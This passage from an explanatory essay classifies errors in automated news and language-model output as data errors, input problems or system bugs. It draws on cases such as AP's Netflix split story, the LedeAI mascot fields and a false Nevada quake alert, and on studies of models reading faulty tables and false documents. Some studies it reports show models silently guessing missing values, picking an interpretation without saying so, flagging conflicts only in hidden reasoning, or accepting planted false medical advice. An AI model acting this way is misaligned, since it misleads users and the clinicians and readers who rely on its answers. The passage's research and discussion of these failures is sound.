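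Netflix split its stock again in November 2025, ten for one, and trading at the new price began on 17 November (Netflix, 2025). Two months later, AP's *Netflix* (2026), another automated story using Zacks data, compared earnings of 56 cents a share with a forecast of 55 cents. Those figures are evidently on the same basis, but this was an easier test than the one in 2015 because Zacks had had weeks to convert its estimates. Neither this story nor the automated report on Netflix's results in July 2026 (AP, 2026) had a sentence about the share price. AP's *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*, published a year after the original error, still had one.

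A check on the output could have stopped the 2015 story without any information about splits. A one-day fall from $702.60 to $98 is a drop of 86%, which would be extraordinary for a company that had just reported a profit. The program could have held any story with such a large change for an editor to review. The Tow Center's guide recommends checking for outliers for this reason. Such a check would also delay some true stories about collapsing companies, so someone has to choose how large a change is suspicious.

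### Did the remaining errors all come from the data?

In January 2015, six months before the Netflix story, the AP described mistakes in its automated earnings reports as rare. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* quotes Philana Patterson, the editor who oversaw the project, as saying that "pretty much the only time" an error would occur was when a number had gone into the system incorrectly. *AP boosts its automated earnings story output* (Roush, 2015) carried the same statement. Ferrara later told the Tow Center that automation had cut the error rate from about 7% to about 1%, and that the remaining errors came from the source data. At 3,000 stories a quarter, 1% would be about 30 stories.

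Arithmetic alone makes some of this plausible. Suppose that six of every 100 stories written by hand contained a reporter's slip and one contained a wrong number from the source. A program that copied its data perfectly would remove the six slips and leave the wrong number. Data errors would then be all of the errors instead of a seventh, without having become more common. Ferrara did attribute most of the improvement to the removal of typing errors and transposed digits.

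The Netflix case only partly supports the AP's claim. If the supplier provided figures in the wrong form, the fault did lie in the data, as the AP would have predicted. But two correct numbers could still produce a false story if one referred to pre-split shares and the other to post-split shares. The AP was confident because it had found and fixed many errors in testing. Splits that take effect on the day of an earnings report are unusual, though, so the tests could have missed the problem.

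There is also no public breakdown of the errors by cause. The Tow Center's guide found that a web search for corrections to Automated Insights stories listed thousands of examples. Most concerned small details, such as where a company was based or when its quarter ended. Those could well be data errors, but a wrong rule for calculating the end of a quarter would produce the same false sentence. It is unclear how the AP counted the errors behind its 1% error rate. The agency published its earnings stories automatically and checked only a sample, according to the Tow Center's *For News Organizations*. A plausible wrong number is harder for readers to notice than a typing mistake and may never be reported, so the true rate could have been higher.

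Data quality also varies a lot between subjects. When the AP planned to automate reports on lower-division college sports, Ferrara found the work harder than expected because coaches often entered the statistics themselves and nobody checked them strictly. The Swedish company United Robots, which generates football reports, once produced wrong headlines because it had the wrong scores, according to *AI-powered journalism*, an article about research by the computer scientist Anya Belz.

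The same article also describes errors caused by system bugs rather than wrong input data. Monok, another Swedish company, uses a program to rewrite existing news articles. The program changed a 7-year-old into a 70-year-old and a Palestinian Harvard student into a Greek one, although the source articles had both details right. Editors caught both errors before publication.

### Gannett's missing mascots

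In August 2023, the Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio newspaper owned by Gannett, published automated high school sports reports from a service called LedeAI. The opening sentence of one report on a boys' soccer match correctly gave the two school names and the 2-1 score. But where each team's mascot should have appeared, the report had the name of a template field in capital letters and square brackets, according to CNN's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* (2023).

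The program published field names where the mascots should have been, but nobody has shown that the score was false. The mascots may have been missing from the data or stored under a name that the program did not look for. Missing data would explain why the program had nothing to insert, but not why it published the field names. A sound template would have left out the mascot and kept the school's name. The failure was therefore mainly a system bug, even if a gap in the record triggered it.

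The reports had other faults that correcting the match data would not have fixed. Several used the same stock phrases, such as "cruise-control" wins, and some repeated the date of a game within a few paragraphs. The newspaper later updated several stories with a note about "errors in coding, programming or style", with no mention of data errors. Jay Allred, LedeAI's chief executive, accepted that there were "legitimate problems", and Gannett paused the experiment in all the local markets that used it.

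The missing mascots embarrassed Gannett, but they were easy to find. A program could search every story for square brackets before publication, and readers knew at once that something had gone wrong. In Quakebot's story, the only sign of the error was a date that readers may not have seen.

### A Nevada earthquake that never happened

A more recent false alert shows that it can be hard to decide whether sensors count as part of the system. On 4 December 2025, the USGS reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The report came from ShakeAlert, an automatic system that tries to warn people a few seconds before shaking reaches them. Reuters reported that phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away (*Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, 2025).

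USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The system interpreted signals from five stations as one earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because of a communications fault, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. Software safeguards should have prevented an alert but were insufficient. In Graff's *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), a scientist who works with the system also says it should have discarded the bad data.

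For the software that combines the signals, the four false readings were data errors. The fifth reading may have recorded real ground movement near the station, but not from an earthquake, and the software mistakenly counted it as evidence of one. The software is also supposed to reject bad readings, so its failure to do so was a system bug. Both diagnoses therefore apply even when we consider only this program.

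For programs further down the chain, the problem was a simple data error. The Sierra Daily News article *Magnitude 5.9 Earthquake Strikes Near Carson City Nevada Causing Strong Shaking* (2025) carried apparently automated text from VolcanoDiscovery, a website about volcanoes and earthquakes. It reported that "dangerous ground shaking occurred" near the epicentre and listed nearby towns with their populations and the shaking they had probably felt, including moderate shaking in Carson City, 14 miles away. The populations and distances may all be right, but there was no earthquake at the reported epicentre.

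The text included a warning that seismologists might revise the magnitude, location and depth, but it did not mention that there might have been no earthquake.

The check for future dates would not have caught this error, because the alert had the right date. Comparing the alert with the USGS website would also have failed at first. In 2017 the website did not show the false earthquake, but in 2025 it did until the agency removed it. The Watchers' *False M5.9 earthquake alert near Dayton, Nevada caused by automated detection error* (2025) confirms that the USGS deleted the event from its official feeds. Asking people in the area would have been a better check, since several police agencies near the supposed epicentre told Reuters that they had felt nothing. But this takes longer than filling in a template, and newspapers automate earthquake stories mainly to publish them quickly.

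## What if the record is true but incomplete or badly laid out?

The old share price in the AP's Netflix story was a real price that nobody had adjusted for the split. Many records similarly contain only true values, but the generator misreads them because something is missing, crowded together or unclearly labelled. This is not a data error, because there is no false value to correct. As with a system bug, the text doesn't match the record, but changing the record can fix the error.

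### How a winner with 90% of the vote got 7.54%

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) studied such errors in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, using ToTTo, a public collection of Wikipedia tables with short written descriptions. Each table has some highlighted cells, and the generator receives only those cells, their headings and the titles above the table. One table covers a 1996 election to the US House of Representatives. It is shown here with a column for each candidate instead of the original's rows, and the highlighted cells are in bold.

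| Detail | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Name | **Eleanor Holmes Norton** | **Sprague Simonds** |
| Share of the vote | 90% | **7.54%** |
| Number of votes | 134,996 | 11,306 |
| Party | Democratic | **Republican** |

Meta's language model Llama 2-13B, given the four bold cells, wrote that Norton "won with 7.54% of the vote" and that Simonds received 22.38%. Simonds actually received 7.54%, and 22.38% appears nowhere in the table. When the input also included Norton's party and vote share, the model reported both candidates' figures correctly.

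Besides the missing 90%, the input had a layout problem. A program flattens each table into a line of text before the model reads it. Each cell keeps its heading, such as "Party" or "%", but nothing marks which candidate the cell belongs to. Only the order of the cells suggested that 7.54 belonged to Simonds.

The input did not contain enough information to work out Norton's share. Subtracting 7.54 from 100 gives 92.46, which is too high because other candidates took some of the vote. The best possible text would have left Norton's share out.

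### Repairing the tables

The researchers gave 754 tables about politics to two sizes of T5, a Google language model, which they had trained on ToTTo. T5-base made factual errors in 124 of its texts (17%) and T5-large in 86 (11%). The researchers looked for problems in the inputs behind these 210 texts, repaired those problems by hand and ran the models again. They also tested two Llama 2 models on 40 of the hardest inputs. In total, they annotated 1,837 texts: 1,508 from T5 before the repairs, 169 from T5 afterwards, and 160 from Llama 2.

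These were some of the problems they found:

| Problem | Example | What the model wrote | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several values in one cell | One cell lists all the candidates in Alaska's 2014 Senate race, with their parties and shares | T5-base had the winner ahead by "45.8% to 3.7%", the shares of the second and third candidates | Give each candidate a row, with separate cells for party and share |
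| Missing cells | A referendum table passes on 53.84% without the word "No" | T5-base reported that voters had approved the proposal | Add the missing choice |
| Unclear heading | "±" stands above the change in each party's share | T5-large wrote that the Liberal Democrats won 11.5%, when they won 10.8% and were down 11.5 points | Spell out the heading |
| Long table with nested headings | A list ranks 435 members of Congress | T5-large described the 435th member as someone who joined late | Separate the headings and keep at most 20 rows |

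Some tables were hard to repair. One gave the result of South Dakota's 1914 Senate election in sentences. The sitting Republican, Coe Crawford, failed to win renomination, and the Democrat Edwin Johnson later won the seat. Three of the four models wrote that Crawford lost the renomination to Johnson, which confuses the party's choice of candidate with the election. Putting the candidates' details in separate cells did not correct the error.

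Overall, though, the number of errors fell sharply.

| Model | Inputs | Errors before repair | Errors after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2-7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2-13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

The T5 percentages are lower because the repairs didn't affect one kind of error. Both before and after the repairs, 20 of T5-base's errors and 21 of T5-large's were damaged letters in foreign names, such as "Pawe Gra" for Paweł Graś. Without these errors, the reduction was 73% for both models.

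The Llama 2 results are harder to interpret because the researchers changed the instructions as well as the tables. A typical prompt for an original table asked only for a one-sentence summary, while one for a repaired table told the model to identify each candidate's party and votes, then find the winner from the highest number. Some of the 76% reduction may therefore come from better instructions. The T5 models received no instructions, so their results are better evidence that the tables themselves mattered.

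Repaired tables also led to more omissions. Llama 2-13B produced 23 error-free texts out of 40, up from 5, but it left out part of the input in 8 texts, up from 4. Its unsupported additions fell only from 7 to 5.

A few of the successes also seem to have been scored generously. After the "±" repair, Llama 2-13B wrote that the Liberal Democrat candidate would "lose by 11.5% of the vote compared to the previous election". The researchers counted this as correct, but many readers would take 11.5% as the margin of defeat. Given the repaired list of Congress members, two models wrote about the 65th Congress, although the table's title refers to the 67th.

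### What a vanished error proves

By the same reasoning as in the rerun test, if repairing the input removes an error, the input contributed to it. The model may also have contributed, because a better model might have handled the original table correctly. To test this, an investigator has to keep the input the same and change the model.

One table, from a page about Chuck DeVore, allows both comparisons. DeVore finished third in a Republican Senate primary in California with 19.3% of the vote, and Carly Fiorina won with 56.4%. The original input lacked some of the candidates' figures.

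| Model | Original input | Repaired input |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | DeVore beats Tom Campbell, who really came second | DeVore beats all four rivals, including Fiorina |
| Llama 2-13B | Fiorina leads, but two other shares are wrong | Fiorina wins with the correct share |

The input mattered for Llama 2-13B. With figures missing, it gave Campbell 20.3% and Al Ramirez 4.0%, neither of which is in the table. Its four percentages add up to 100, so they would have looked plausible to a reader. With the complete table and new instructions, it stopped inventing percentages. But T5-base had the same complete table and still got the winner wrong, so the model mattered too.

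The T5 models often favoured the person named in the page's title, even when that person had lost. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect the models learned this pattern from the ToTTo training examples.

Another table, which lists Joseph Haslet's campaigns for governor in 1804 and 1807, needed almost no repair. It gives Haslet 48% and his opponent 52% each time. The researchers added the parties and changed the heading "Subject" to "Candidate", but the output of both T5 models still had Haslet winning both elections. Llama 2-13B's output had him winning in 1804 with 48% and his opponent winning in 1807 with 52%. The table is unlikely to explain that difference, because its two rows have the same layout.

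The study also does not show how often a badly laid out table causes an error, because the researchers repaired only inputs that had led to faulty texts. T5-large wrote 60% of its original texts without errors or omissions, and some of the tables behind those texts probably had crowded cells or unclear headings too.

### Does layout matter for newer models?

In *Input Matters*, the same team (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025) tested newer models on a larger task. They gave Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B detailed logs of 30 professional basketball games, each with more than 450 plays, and presented each log in three layouts. They annotated the 180 resulting summaries and found 3,312 errors.

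The unstructured version kept the original descriptions, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The row version had separate columns for details such as the player, action, distance and score. The third version used JSON, a format that nests labelled values, so each play contained its own time, team, players and score.

| Layout | Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | Llama errors per 100 words | Qwen errors per 100 words |
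|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Rows | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON reduced the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen compared with the unstructured logs, even though it was more than five times as long. One summary of an unstructured log had the Los Angeles Lakers "tie the game at 130-129", when the score was actually 123-123.

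The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of layout. The unstructured logs also contained less information, because they gave players' initials and surnames while the other versions gave full names. Qwen sometimes filled in the wrong player, including one who was on neither team. But wrong names can't explain the whole difference. Llama made 0.66 name errors per 100 words across the three layouts, and Qwen made 0.80. If summaries were about equally long in each layout and every name error came from the unstructured logs, name errors would account for roughly 2.0 of Llama's 4.9 extra errors per 100 words, and 2.4 of Qwen's 3.9. The researchers also adjusted the instructions for each layout, which could have affected the results.

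Even with JSON, Llama would make about nine errors in a summary of average length, and Qwen would make about eleven. Both models sometimes credited LeBron James with baskets that a less famous teammate had scored.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to layout. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested how well 11 models wrote database queries from descriptions of the database in four formats. Average accuracy was between 72% and 75% in every format. For the three strongest models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), accuracy differed by 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points between the best and worst formats. For the five open models, the difference was 9.8 to 20.1 points. But all four formats were tidy, so this was an easier test than a table with several candidates in one cell.

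Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, made larger changes. They gave eight models questions about spreadsheets and other data files, along with tools for running code. Some changes, such as converting units or splitting a table into several linked ones, left the correct answer the same. When a model had originally answered a question correctly, these changes caused errors in 9.1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, the best model, and 37% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the worst.

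Reordering rows or columns did relatively little harm. Adding rows explicitly labeled as not being observations did the most harm for every model. A person who read the label would know to ignore those rows, so these errors come mainly from the models.

### When the answer is not in the record

A system that is better at reading records can cope with a poor layout, but it can't fill in a missing value unless the value can be worked out from the rest of the record. Otherwise, it has to detect the gap and either leave the value out or ask for it.

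Shi and colleagues also made other questions unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column or giving two different columns the same heading. A model scored 1 if it declined to answer for the right reason, and 0.5 if it pointed out the problem but answered anyway. GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 24%, and no other model reached 15%. Across all the models, the average was 16.5% when information was missing but only 0.46% when values or headings conflicted. The models almost never pointed out that two columns shared a heading.

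Warning a model about possible faults doesn't solve the problem. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to look out for missing values, inconsistent formats and other faults in tables. When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79% when the tables mixed formats, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds", and to 51% when values were missing. The questions with missing values could still be answered correctly by calculating the value from other columns or, where that wasn't possible, excluding the incomplete row.

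*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Five models read about an invented world and were asked about facts that the text did not contain. They invented no answers in 5,760 attempts. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged only 13.6% on Shi and colleagues' unanswerable questions.

The difference probably comes from the task. Eliav asked directly for the missing fact, so a model that looked for it would find nothing. In the spreadsheet questions, the missing value was often one step in a longer calculation, and a model could substitute something else and continue. The election tables are more like the spreadsheets. Nobody asked Llama 2 for Norton's share, but a report of an election normally includes the winner's percentage, and the model had a percentage available.

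Models also tend to choose between possible meanings without telling the user. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions about databases. Even when a model could answer each interpretation separately, it gave all the answers to the ambiguous question only 12% to 28% of the time.

Asking for clarification can help. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026), a model's success rate on one set of ambiguous requests rose from 26% to 67% when it could ask questions, and to 86% when it received all the necessary clarifications. Many of the ambiguities were in the requests rather than the data, but an unclear heading such as "±" also forces a model to choose between possible meanings.

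### When training texts and records do not match

Gaps in records can also cause errors during training. If the example texts contain facts missing from their records, a model can learn to add similar facts that its input doesn't support.

The records are incomplete in RotoWire, a collection of basketball reports by journalists, each paired with a box score, the table of player and team statistics for the game. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2019) found that only about 60% of the reports' content could be matched to the box scores. For example, one journalist wrote that Dwight Howard had just returned after missing 11 games with a knee injury, but the box score did not cover injuries.

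Wang classified the unsupported statements about statistics or schedules in 30 reports. About 44% were about past performances and 21% were about the teams' schedules. Events during the game and conclusions drawn from the statistics each made up about 15%, and the rest combined several players' figures. The statements about schedules may explain why the system in Thomson and Reiter's example invented the Phoenix Suns' next game.

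In an example from Wang, a trained system described Howard's game, which the Houston Rockets won 108-96. It wrote that Houston trailed by eight points at half-time, then outscored Denver 59-42 to win "on the road". Houston was playing at home, and those numbers would give a nine-point win, not a twelve-point one. The system had learned to write comeback stories, but the box score did not contain the facts for one.

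Wang then removed most of the unsupported content from the training reports and retrained three systems. The share of extracted facts that matched the box score rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for one system, from 87.5% to 91.5% for another, and from 91.9% to 93.1% for the third. The real improvement may be larger, because this score excludes invented statements that have no entry in the box score, such as those about injuries or future games. However, the third system's reports became so repetitive that they almost always described one team as "the superior shooters".

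In the restaurant data that Dušek and colleagues cleaned, the fault was mostly the opposite, because the human writers often left facts out. Correcting both omissions and additions cut TGen's error rate from 4.27% to 0.12%. Correcting only the omissions cut it to 0.53%, and correcting only the additions cut it to 3.09%.

Cleaning the data also reduced errors more than checking the output did. TGen normally generates several candidate sentences and picks the one that seems to match the record best. With the cleaned data and without this check, its error rate was 0.97%, far below the rate with the check and the original data. The cleaning helped even though the script that corrected the records had an error rate of about 4% itself.

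Habits learned from mismatched examples may also explain why the T5 models kept getting DeVore's result wrong. They were trained on tens of thousands of ToTTo examples, many of which probably lacked important cells too, and the researchers repaired only the test inputs. Llama 2 had no special training on ToTTo and read the repaired table correctly.

### How to classify a faulty input

A simple rule covers most cases. Imagine giving the record, and nothing else, to a careful person who knows the subject.

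- If the person would reach the same false conclusion as the generator, it is a data error.
- If the person would see that the record doesn't settle the question, it is an input problem. The generator is also at fault if it states an answer anyway.
- If the person would reach the right conclusion, it is a system bug, although a better layout might still have prevented it.

| Fault in the input | Example | What a careful person would conclude | Diagnosis |
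|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, with a visible gap | Norton's vote share | The share is unknown | Input problem, plus a system bug if the generator fills the gap |
| Missing, with no sign of a gap | Two goals left out of a match log | The team lost | Data error |
| Out of date, but presented as current | A company's former headquarters | The company is still there | Data error |
| Out of date, but clearly dated | Last month's share price, reported as today's | The price may have changed | System bug |
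| Ambiguous | A dividend that could be quarterly or yearly | Either is possible | Input problem |
| Mislabelled | A foundry listed as a sculpture's creator | The foundry designed it | Data error |
| Complete but awkward | Several candidates' results in one cell | The right result, after some effort | System bug, with the layout contributing |

The second part of the rule divides responsibility between the record and the generator. Other researchers have drawn similar distinctions for language models that answer from retrieved documents. Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated errors by whether the documents contained enough information to answer. When they did not, the stronger models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this an "abstention failure" and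 counts it as an error by the generator. That seems right, but fixing the generator would only stop it from guessing, and someone would still have to supply the missing fact.

Whether a mistake is a system bug or an input problem can depend on who the careful person is. Someone who follows British elections would know that "±" means the change since the last election, so misreading it would be a system bug, but someone new to the subject might have to guess, which would make it an input problem. The careful person should probably be the kind of reader the table was made for. An organisation that keeps an error log should decide this in advance, or two people could classify the same mistake differently.

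## Do language models repeat a wrong document or correct it?

A template can only print what the record contains, but a language model has also learned facts in training. If the record gives Mozart's birthplace as Vienna, the model may repeat the error or correct it to "Salzburg". But if the record is right and the model has learned the wrong city, overriding the record would introduce an error.

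The problem arises mostly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches documents or the web for passages relevant to a user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The passages are the input record. RAG lets a model answer questions about recent events and private files that were not in its training data, so the documents should often override what the model learned in training.

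### Altering one fact in a document

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both kinds of mistake in six models of the time. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They first asked each question without the document, to find out what the model had learned, then altered the answer in the document and asked again with it attached. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones.

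| Model | Document wrong, learned answer right: repeated the document | Document wrong, learned answer right: kept the learned answer | Document right, learned answer wrong: used the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

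The last column matters because a model could avoid every error in the first column by ignoring all documents, which would make RAG pointless. A model that always copied the document, or always ignored it, would average 50% over the two situations. Llama-3 did no better, partly because many of its answers matched neither the document nor what it had learned. Claude Opus reached 74%.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when the document listed 30, and 45 mg when the document listed 45. When the document listed 300, it went back to 20 mg. Rejecting an absurd value is sensible, but the answer is then correct only if the value the model learned in training is correct.

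Another of the paper's examples seems to contain an unintended data error. It gives the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating as 49.45, presumably with the minutes missing, since 49.45 seconds would mean skating at about 730 km/h. GPT-4o gave the same figure with and without the unaltered document, and the researchers counted it as correct.

### What makes repetition likelier

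The models repeated small alterations more often than large ones. When a man's birthplace in a document was changed from Simferopol to Sevastopol, another Crimean city, GPT-4o repeated the error. When it was changed to "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o answered Simferopol. Without a document it had answered Kharkiv, so it may have worked out the real name from the made-up one or from the rest of the document. Unfortunately, real data errors tend to be small. In many of the number conflicts that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia, the numbers differed by only one.

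For a model to repeat a false value, the rest of the document also has to fit it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarises the earlier research. In 2021, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage and found that models mostly kept to what they had learned in training. A later study attributed this to the crudeness of the swaps, after finding that models readily followed false documents that were coherent and convincing.

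At least one small recent model follows both kinds of false document. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 400 questions from each of two older collections, one with swapped names and the other, ConflictQA, with more coherent false evidence. The model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the learned one for 88% of the questions with swapped names and 98% of those from ConflictQA. These figures compare the probabilities of two given answers, so the model may write the false answer more or less often.

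A language model is also more likely to repeat a wrong document when it has low confidence in the answer it learned. Wu and colleagues measured confidence using the probability that a model assigns to each word or part of a word it writes. In all six subject areas, the models they examined followed the document more often when their original answer had a low probability.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) separates conflicts within the training data, where texts give different versions of a fact, from conflicts between the document and what the model learned. Facts that change over time often cause conflicts within the training data. An earlier study cited in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that documents were less effective at changing a model's answer when its training data conflicted. So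 uncertainty does not always make a model follow the document. If a fact was rare in the training data, the model may accept the document's version, but if the training data contained several versions, the model may keep producing one of them.

When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four extra documents per question, the models repeated the false value less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

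### Recent models and convincing documents

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 suitable ones that every model already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for the most plausible wrong answer. The documents came in three styles, ranging from a social-media post to a scientific article.

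In a multiple-choice test with encyclopedia-style documents, the models chose the false document's answer in most cases, more often than on ConflictQA and much more often than on FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark with claims that contradict common sense. Only about a third of all responses mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most and prompted the fewest warnings.

Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when its response mentioned the conflict. In most failures, the answer showed no sign of a conflict, but Gemini and Qwen also quite often mentioned it and still chose the false answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning text, which many chat services hide, than in the explanation for the user.

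The researchers then asked for realistic pieces of writing based on the documents, such as a personal blog post or an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the text was for an official purpose, but was less likely to flag the problem when it did write the text. Only these two models became more reluctant when the stakes were higher.

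Plausibility again made the biggest difference. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This is partly to be expected, because the plausibility ratings came from the models themselves rather than from experts, and a model that rates a false document as plausible is unlikely to flag it. Still, warnings are rarest for the errors that readers are also likely to miss.

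The 86 questions can't show how often models repeat errors in ordinary use. The researchers chose tempting wrong answers and supported each with a whole document, whereas a typical data error is one bad value in an otherwise true record. On the other hand, the models demonstrably had the right answers available, which they wouldn't for something like last night's score.

### A false detail in a medical record

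A hospital might use a language model to summarise a patient's notes or suggest the next step in treatment. If the notes contain a false detail, a faithful summary will repeat it, and a doctor might act on it.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary advice. The study also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

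Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of cases based on discharge notes but only 8.9% of those based on Reddit. The results covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, though Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% overall, while some small models accepted over 60%. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

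Mount Sinai's researchers conclude that a claim's wording affects these models' responses more than its correctness does. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the statements differed in content as well as wording. A myth that circulates on Reddit has probably attracted many rebuttals, some of which would be in the training data, while a recommendation that a researcher has just made up has no published rebuttals.

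The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, and that the study did not measure effects on patients.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a claim's source more directly. They built 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer. They presented the sentence, at random, as a plain statement, a patient's belief, or an extract from an official document such as a guideline or discharge note. They tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning.

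Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been right, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these switched to the very answer that the false sentence supported. The source of the sentence made a large difference:

| Presented as | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A patient's belief | 18.5% |
| A plain statement | 65.2% |
| An official document | 69.5% |

Official wording had only about four points more effect than a plain statement. Models were far more careful with claims attributed to patients, which was a larger difference. That seems reasonable, since "the patient believes that the limit is 2 mm" can be true even if the actual limit is different.

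The content of the error also mattered. Invented exceptions to a rule changed 64.1% of right answers and false thresholds changed 60.9%, but a prominent irrelevant detail changed only 20.9%. Thresholds and exceptions are short entries in a guideline or table, much like the values in a text generator's input records.

Medical knowledge did not stop the models from changing right answers to wrong ones. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions, 83.5%, but 65.0% of its right answers became wrong. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3%, and 36.1% of its right answers became wrong. Extra reasoning lowered this share by about three percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised it for both Gemini models, in one case from 37.5% to 54.0%. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly found that models often carried out flawed medical requests despite having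 the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

A panel of clinicians, medical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the responses. In 34 of them (38%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. But the reviewed sample had a larger share of wrong answers (75 of 89) than the benchmark as a whole, so 38% is not a good estimate of how often a false sentence leads to an answer that could cause serious harm. In a separate check of the questions, reviewers judged that the original answer was still right after the false sentence was added in only 84% of cases, so a few of the models' apparent failures may have been defensible.

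Several changes reduced the share of right answers that became wrong. The share was 18.7% when the models received a true sentence supporting the right answer along with false sentences supporting every other option. On one difficult set of questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources cut the share from 81.5% to 16.1%, though it was still 40.7% for a smaller Gemini model. A warning that the added text might be false helped less, reducing the share by 10 to 14 points for three models.

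These experiments all put a false statement into every test case, so they measure how models respond to errors, not how often patient records contain them. If 1 in 100 discharge notes had a false recommendation and a model accepted 46% of those recommendations, about 46 of every 10,000 notes would lead to a repeated error. If 1 in 10 notes had one, about 460 would. A hospital therefore needs to measure the error rate of its own records before it can estimate the risk from a particular model.

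### When a search engine answers from a bad page

In 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Some early answers became notorious, including one that recommended eating rocks and one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

In *AI Overviews*, Google mainly blames the sources. Almost nobody had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so there was little good material on the subject. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the overview "faithfully linked" to it. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum. Google adds that the system misinterpreted the language on a page in a small number of cases. Google then limited the use of satire and user-written content, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question.

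A false page is a data error and a misread page is a system bug, but the answer about eating rocks is harder to classify than Google's account implies. Although the overview matched the words of the satirical article, a careful reader would not have concluded that people should eat rocks. By the rule for faulty inputs, the mistake was therefore a system bug.

Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT also described bixonimania as a real eye condition, although the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström had invented it in 2024 to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Careful readers would have caught the fabrication. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team's papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and that at least one said it was made up. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three human researchers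 also cited the papers in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes two more recent overviews that show other ways an answer can go wrong.

- Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview answered 1987. The museum opened in May 1986. One of the linked pages had no date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. A careful reader would have seen that these pages did not settle the question, so this was an input problem, and the system was also at fault for picking a year without mentioning the conflict.
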